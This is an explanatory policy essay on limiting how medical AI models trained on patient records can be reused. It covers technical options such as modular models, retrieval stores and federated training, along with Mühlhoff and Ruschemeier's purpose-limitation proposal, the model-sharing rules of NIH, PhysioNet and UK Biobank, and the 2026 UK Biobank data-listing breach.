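Deleting a FlexOlmo module is meant to remove all of its owner's data, and in the basic version it does, because that data never affected any other weights. No unlearning method for large language models can support a claim nearly as strong.

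That promise may be hard to keep in a finished chatbot. Some of the same researchers extended the approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing the shared layers during these stages badly hurt performance, so they let each owner's training change those layers too and averaged the results. Deleting a module then leaves its owner's influence in the shared layers. The developer could repeat the averaging without that owner and retrain the router, which takes little computation, but only if it had kept everyone's separate versions.

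Each module also belongs to a data owner rather than to a patient, so if Ruth withdraws from the depression study, the university can either delete the whole module or retrain it without her data. Retraining could be expensive, since Shi and colleagues trained each module on 50 billion tokens, though a few thousand patients' notes would contain far fewer. Smaller modules would make it practical to have more of them. *FlexMoRE* (2026) compressed FlexOlmo's modules so that the model needed about a third of the memory and did as well or better on most tests.

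With enough modules, a hospital could match each one to a purpose. For example, it might train one module on the notes from the depression study, switch it on for researchers studying relapse, and leave it off for everyone else. This is closer to technical purpose limitation than anything VaultGemma offers, and it addresses the third loss, the reuse of a model for something new. But it works only while the hospital or someone it trusts runs the model. If the operator publishes the weights, an insurer can switch on any of the modules. The design helps with the first loss only by letting the university reverse its decision to train.

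### Keeping records out of the weights

A hospital can also keep its records in a searchable store and let a model consult them when it answers a question. If a psychiatrist asks when a patient last changed drugs, a search program finds the relevant notes and the model uses them to answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if the hospital deletes a note from the store, the model cannot use it in the next answer.

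This deals with the first loss, because nobody trains on Ruth's notes. It also helps with the third, because anyone who copies the weights gets none of her information. The hospital can check who is asking and why before each search, which nobody can do for information inside a model's weights. Looking up Ruth's history to treat her also matches the purpose for which she gave it.

Disclosure remains a risk, and in one respect it is worse, because the data store holds the patient's exact words. A careless access rule would expose them to anyone who asked. The hospital also has to make sure the chatbot company does not keep the conversations and later train on them.

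Adding noise to search scores is a poor substitute for access rules. A search program ranks records by a similarity score, and *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to those scores to provide differential privacy. In one test, a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 55.5% of questions correctly with ordinary search and 39.4% with an ε of 1. The baseline, apparently the model's score without any search, was about 46%, so the protected search was worse than none. Accuracy mostly recovered at an ε of 100, but the privacy guarantee is meaningless at that level.

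A store is also less useful for finding patterns. A model can read a few dozen notes for one answer, but it cannot read two million records to work out who is likely to relapse. *Query, Don't Train* (2025) proposes a partial solution: making predictions by querying a database of health records instead of training a model on them. A hospital could log each query and decide whether to allow it. There may be no good alternative to training for a model like Comet, which learns from the order of events in millions of medical histories.

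### Training that travels to the hospital

Federated training keeps patient records in each hospital. A central server sends every hospital the same model weights, and each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back the updated weights. The server then averages these updates, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and starts another round.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested federated training on coded records of 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems. The federated models performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the records together, and gained most of the benefit within five to ten rounds.

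Federated training keeps the original notes away from the company that runs the server, so the company cannot sell them or use them for another project. But the shared weights are still trained on the notes and can memorize them. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) mixed real clinical notes into the training data of three simulated participants, repeating some notes ten times. When the participants adjusted all of the weights, the models reproduced the notes at what the researchers call "alarmingly high rates". Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) reduced this by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, though some memorization remained. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) found that less training text could be extracted from federated models than from models trained on pooled data, but more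 than from untrained ones.

Federated training therefore reduces the second loss somewhat but barely affects the other two. Training on Ruth's notes inside her own hospital is as much a new use of them as training on them elsewhere, although the hospital can refuse to take part in the next round. Once the server has the averaged weights, whoever runs it can use them for anything.

Hospitals may not always need to share a model. In Burkhart and colleagues' tests, a hospital's own model became competitive with the federated one after about 3,000 training examples. With longer training, pooling all three systems' records raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. The models predicted common intensive care outcomes, such as low blood pressure, and shared data would probably help more with rare diseases. But for routine predictions, a large hospital could train a model on its own patients,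 use it only for their care and never share the weights.

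## Rules that tie a trained model to a purpose

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' data and never shares the weights can control how the model is used. If it sells or publishes the weights, it largely loses that control, even if nobody can extract patient records from them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to assign a purpose to the model itself, and a few research bodies already restrict trained models in similar ways.

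### A purpose for the model

The hospital group in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example sells an insurer a model that predicts psychiatric diagnoses from voices. The insurer could build it into a larger risk calculation that never stores or displays a diagnosis, so that the caller learns only the price. It could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own model instead.

Employers might want the same model. An interview with both researchers, heise online's *AI models*, mentions a company that offers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, but a developer could argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion.

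Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules:

- Nobody may train, use or pass on a model except for the purposes for which its training data was collected.
- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and must keep the training and the model to that purpose.

The rule on models would block the sale to the insurer, and the rule on datasets would stop the insurer from training a model on the anonymised recordings. Both rules would apply whether or not the data or weights are anonymous.

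Suppose the university declares that its relapse model is for psychiatric care. A clinic in another city could use the model, and a company could sell it to clinics. An employer could not use it to screen job applicants, even if a firm acquired the model in a takeover years later and sold it to the employer.

The GDPR cannot tie an anonymous model to a purpose. Even when it applies again to the insurer's caller, the purpose the volunteers agreed to does not protect her, because she was never in the study. The AI Act regulates particular uses, including hiring and health insurance, and does not treat selling a model to someone with a different use as a risk in itself. For high-risk systems, it requires developers to document why personal data was originally collected, but the new purpose does not have to match the original one. The European Health Data Space's bans on insurance and hiring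 uses may not apply to trained models.

Ruschemeier argues in the interview that consent is the wrong tool here, because people who agree to share their data unknowingly decide for everyone the model might be used on. The argument is persuasive because Ruth can reasonably decide what happens to her own notes, but she has no particular right to decide whether an insurer may use the model to score strangers.

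### Who would enforce it

Under the proposal, a developer would first check that the purpose of the training data fits the purpose of the model, then assess how others might misuse the model. If the developer found a high-risk use, such as hiring, it would have to register the model in a public database.

A developer would need the authority's permission to publish the weights of a registered model. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets approved users send queries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the European Commission's AI Office as the authority. They would exempt research projects during training and require the model's purpose to be registered afterwards.

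Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a plan that relies heavily on developers to judge their own models. They criticise the AI Act for letting companies decide that their systems are not high-risk, but their plan does not require a developer to register if it finds no high-risk use. The developer would have to publish its assessment if it releases the model's weights, so outsiders could at least challenge a poor one.

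The proposal also doesn't specify how precisely a developer must word the purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example is "medical care", which would cover Comet and nearly everything a hospital does. Ruth would learn far more from "predicting relapse in depression", but a team could not then use the model to study anxiety. They consider the GDPR's compatibility test too vague and prefer something like the lists of permitted and prohibited purposes in the European Health Data Space. As of a 2025 talk announcement, they were still developing the criteria for registering and restricting models.

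The proposal's requirement that models built under the GDPR's research exemptions stay within research needs rewording. Read literally, it would prevent a hospital from using the relapse model to treat patients, which is presumably what the university built it for.

### Rules already in force

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of human genetic data. Researchers apply to use the data for a stated project and sign an agreement not to pass on the data or any "Data Derivative". On 28 March 2025, NIH announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* that it considers generative models trained on this data, "including model parameters", to be Data Derivatives.

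Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use. But they "may not share the model" except with collaborators who also have approval, and they "may not retain" it when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to keep using the model. They also may not enter the data into public AI tools.

Of the rules in force, NIH's 2025 notice comes closest to treating model weights like the records behind them. It is meant to be temporary. In a later request for comments, NIH called it a pause and explained that models might memorize and leak data. In December 2025, NIH proposed a wider policy on controlled-access data, with comments due by 18 March 2026 (NIH, 2025). In its response, the American Medical Informatics Association asked NIH to cover derived datasets explicitly (AMIA). NIH does not appear to have issued its promised guidance on models yet, so the 2025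 notice presumably still applies.

PhysioNet, a website run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes the MIMIC hospital records under a licence that allows only scientific research and forbids users to share access. It asks researchers to treat models trained on such data as sensitive and, if they want to share them, to do so through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original records. Anyone who downloads such a model there therefore accepts the same research-only limit as someone who downloads the records. This is quite close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, and it shares the awkward result that a hospital could not use the model for care.

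Researchers have not always shared models trained on MIMIC notes through PhysioNet. Me-LLaMA, which was trained partly on these notes, is available there. But in 2019 another team released Clinical BERT, a smaller language model trained on about two million MIMIC notes, which anyone can download without signing PhysioNet's agreement.

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, is more permissive. In UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, it lets researchers own the models they train and license them to others "on such terms as they see reasonably fit". They must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved researchers. They may not share a model that can do any of the following:

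- retrieve actual data about participants, in whole or part;
- generate "equivalent (actual or synthetic) participant-level data";
- otherwise give users something comparable to working with the participants' data.

The researcher decides whether a model fails this test, although the researcher is also the person who wants to share it.

Some secure environments keep every model inside, which avoids the question of how it may be used elsewhere. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train models there and export suitable results, but not the models. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British health studies, had the same export ban in December 2025 but still considered requests to import models. By May 2026 it had banned imports too.

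| Body | Who may hold the weights | What they may use the model for |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (generative models) | Approved users, until the project closes | The approved project |
| PhysioNet | People who accept the dataset's agreement | Scientific research |
| UK Biobank | Anyone the researcher chooses, if the model passes the test | Whatever the researcher's licence allows |
| Genomics England and UK LLC | Nobody outside the secure environment | Research inside it |

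Nearly all of these restrictions exist because a model might leak records. UK LLC, for instance, says it bans exports because weights might contain sensitive information about participants. If a developer could prove that its model leaked nothing, perhaps by using differential privacy, most of the stated case for restricting it would disappear, even though this is the kind of model that worries Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier.

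The gap is clearest in UK Biobank's terms. According to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*, the charity no longer accepts applications from insurance companies. But its AI guidance contains no instruction for researchers to keep insurers from licensing a finished model. An insurer needs only a risk score, and a model that outputs nothing else would also be the most likely to pass the test.

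### What happens to Delphi-2M's weights

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues described Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, September 2025). They trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, along with their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. Like Comet and Foresight, it learns to predict the next event in a history, and it also estimates when that event will occur. It covers more than 1,000 diseases.

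The model has about 2.2 million weights, or between five and six per participant. At four bytes per weight, the file would be about 9 megabytes, small enough to email.

Shmatko and colleagues then ran the model, with its weights unchanged, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. The predictions were somewhat less accurate but still useful. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about disease. It also supports Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's point that whoever holds such a model can apply it to people who never joined the study.

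Under UK Biobank's terms, researchers own the weights of the models they train but must return them to UK Biobank. Another approved team could then use the weights for a different health project, which the participants' consent allows because it covers health-related research in general.

Sharing the weights with anyone else is harder to reconcile with the terms. Delphi-2M can generate invented health histories, which its developers present as an advantage because other researchers could use them without access to real patients' data. Read literally, the terms prohibit sharing a model that generates synthetic participant-level data. That wording seems too broad for a model that produces only diagnosis codes and ages, and UK Biobank might well interpret it less strictly. In any case, the restriction would depend on the kind of output the model produces, so it would apply equally to a cancer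 charity and an insurer.

### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank controls its records mostly through contracts, and in 2026 those controls failed publicly. From 2012, approved researchers could download data with names removed after their institution signed an agreement to keep it secure, use it only for the approved project and delete it when the project ended. In 2024 UK Biobank moved nearly all new work to an online platform and blocked downloads of its original data files.

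On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings, according to a report by the charity's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered consultancy or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' data. One of the three described records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes.

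The hospitals involved said that a postgraduate student had used a colleague's login in one case and a temporary employee had done the same in another. The third case remained unexplained. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported it as research results, which the platform let users download without a check.

Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank banned the institutions, closed the platform and wrote to the participants. It believes nobody bought the data, although one of its contractors obtained participant-level data linked to one listing. It knows of no case in which anyone has identified a participant without that person's help.

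The older downloads may be a bigger problem. About 1,500 institutions could download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Researchers have also posted participants' data on the code-sharing website GitHub, usually by accident. Under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, researchers who do this risk permanent bans and legal proceedings. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had complained that UK Biobank undermined in practice the safeguards it promised.

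The committee also acknowledges "instances" in which researchers used data for purposes that would not count as health research, but it does not say how many. Thousands of projects have used the data, and the known breaches are few. But UK Biobank learned of the listings from a tip-off, so it cannot reliably say how many others there were.

Its contracts worked better after the breach than before it. Analysts could trace the data to particular projects, partly by matching the coded participant identifiers in a seller's screenshot to those supplied to one team. Model weights contain no such identifiers to match. A developer can hide a watermark in a model, but retraining may remove it.

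Deletion clauses are also weaker for models than for records. In an April 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a peer described leading a study that used exercise tests from about 100,000 participants to develop algorithms for detecting an irregular heartbeat. The team followed the rules and deleted the data after publishing its paper in 2020, but this would not have changed the algorithms.

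The committee warns of a "reasonable prospect" of someone getting a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data by prompting it, and asks for an urgent review. If the committee is right about this risk, many researchers should be failing the test in UK Biobank's AI guidance. Anyone can already download the weights of a brain-scan model pretrained on more than 42,000 scans, most of them apparently from UK Biobank. However, a model that only analyses scans may well pass the test.

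The charity's chief executive announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Researchers would at first be unable to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, with an automated system planned for early 2027. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could return to their projects. These checks should make it much harder to smuggle out records, but they will keep a model tied to its purpose only if someone also asks what the recipient plans to do with it.

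### When someone changes the model

Suppose the university licenses its relapse model to a clinic for psychiatric care only, and an insurer wants it.

If a clinic employee passes the insurer an exact copy of the model, the university can sue the clinic for breach of contract. The insurer never signed the licence, so the university would need another claim against it, such as misuse of a trade secret. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would help because it would bind everyone who uses the model. The university could at least prove where the model came from, since the weights would be identical.

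The insurer could then fine-tune the copy on its own customers' claims. Most of the weights would change only slightly, so an expert who had both files could probably still show that one came from the other. Text that the original model had memorized might also remain. But the insurer would keep its file private, and the university would have no reason to ask for it unless someone disclosed the copying.

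Merging makes a model's origin less clear. A developer can average the weights of two models that have the same design and a common ancestor, so that a weight of 0.30 in one and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40. The merged model may have some of the abilities of both. If one parent was for psychiatric care and the other for marketing, then under a strict rule nobody may use the merged model, because the two purposes do not overlap. A developer who merged ten models would need to trace the purpose of each.

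The insurer can distill the relapse model without a copy of its weights. It collects many medical histories, gets the relapse model to score them, and trains a new model to give the same scores. The new model may differ in design and size, and comparing weights would not reveal the copying. Hosted access makes distillation harder, because the university can check who its users are and notice when one sends 100,000 queries in a week. But the university cannot easily stop a clinic that makes ordinary queries over several years and keeps the answers.

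Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model, to generate synthetic health histories, then trained a second model only on those. The second model predicted disease almost as well as the original. They did this to protect privacy, and the method is promising for that purpose. But the second model was never trained on a real participant's record, so a rule covering only models trained on participants' data might not apply to it.

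Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say that their rule would prohibit indirect as well as direct reuse, which would in principle cover the insurer's distilled model. But it would be hard to detect such a model and to decide how far the rule should extend. A distilled model that reproduces every score is plainly a breach, but nobody would want to call it a breach if a textbook author learned from the relapse model that poor sleep predicts relapse and an insurer then read the textbook. Regulators would have to draw a line between these cases, probably by asking whether the new developer could have built the model without systematic access to the old one.

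### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that developers cannot name a purpose for a general-purpose model. In response to the ICO's consultation on generative AI, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, distinguished pretraining from later adaptation and argued that an organisation specifies a use only when adapting the model. If so, a purpose declared at the start would be either meaninglessly broad or false.

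That fairly describes how developers work, but it does not show that they should be free to use any data. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules, a company that cannot name a purpose matching the depression study's cannot pretrain a chatbot on the study's notes, but it can still use data that people provided for general use. Ruschemeier says large companies should have to prove where their training data came from, although she is "not particularly hopeful" that they will.

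A list of prohibited uses would be easier to apply to general models than a single permitted purpose. A licence could forbid scoring applicants for jobs or insurance while allowing everything else. Ruth would get less than she was promised, because the model could still write advertisements, but the licence would prevent the uses most likely to hurt people.

Open release is a more serious difficulty. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would not forbid publishing a model but would bind whoever downloads it. They think it could even make open release easier to defend. The rule should influence hospitals and large insurers, which have lawyers and answer to regulators, but it will do much less to restrain a small recruitment firm in another country.

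Ruschemeier also argues that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they require a certain infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. This is true of training the largest chatbots, but not of running a small medical model such as Delphi-2M, which would fit on any phone. Because the authority cannot recall copies of a model that size once it is published, its decision about publication matters far more than anything it does later.

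Researchers can also object that the rules would prevent useful work. A model built to study heart disease may also help with dementia, a purpose nobody could have declared in advance. NIH's requirement to delete models when a project closes also makes it harder for others to check published results. When UK Biobank's platform closed, researchers reported interrupted analyses and threatened thesis deadlines, which gives some idea of the disruption strict controls can cause. A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre called large studies of this kind "indispensable" to understanding how cancer starts.

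Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that research loses more if volunteers stop trusting it, but the figures from UK Biobank only weakly support this. By 22 May 2026, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing after the listings. Earlier news reports about insurance companies using the data had led to 31 withdrawals. Most people who have already given years of data evidently do not leave over a scandal, though the figures do not measure how many others will decline to join the next study.

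Much of the research that reuses trained models could continue under a purpose limit. A team that trained a model to study heart disease could apply to use it for dementia, and an authority could approve the new use just as ethics boards approve new studies. The delay would be a real drawback, particularly for small teams. An insurer could apply too, but it would have to explain publicly why it wanted a model trained on psychiatric patients' data.
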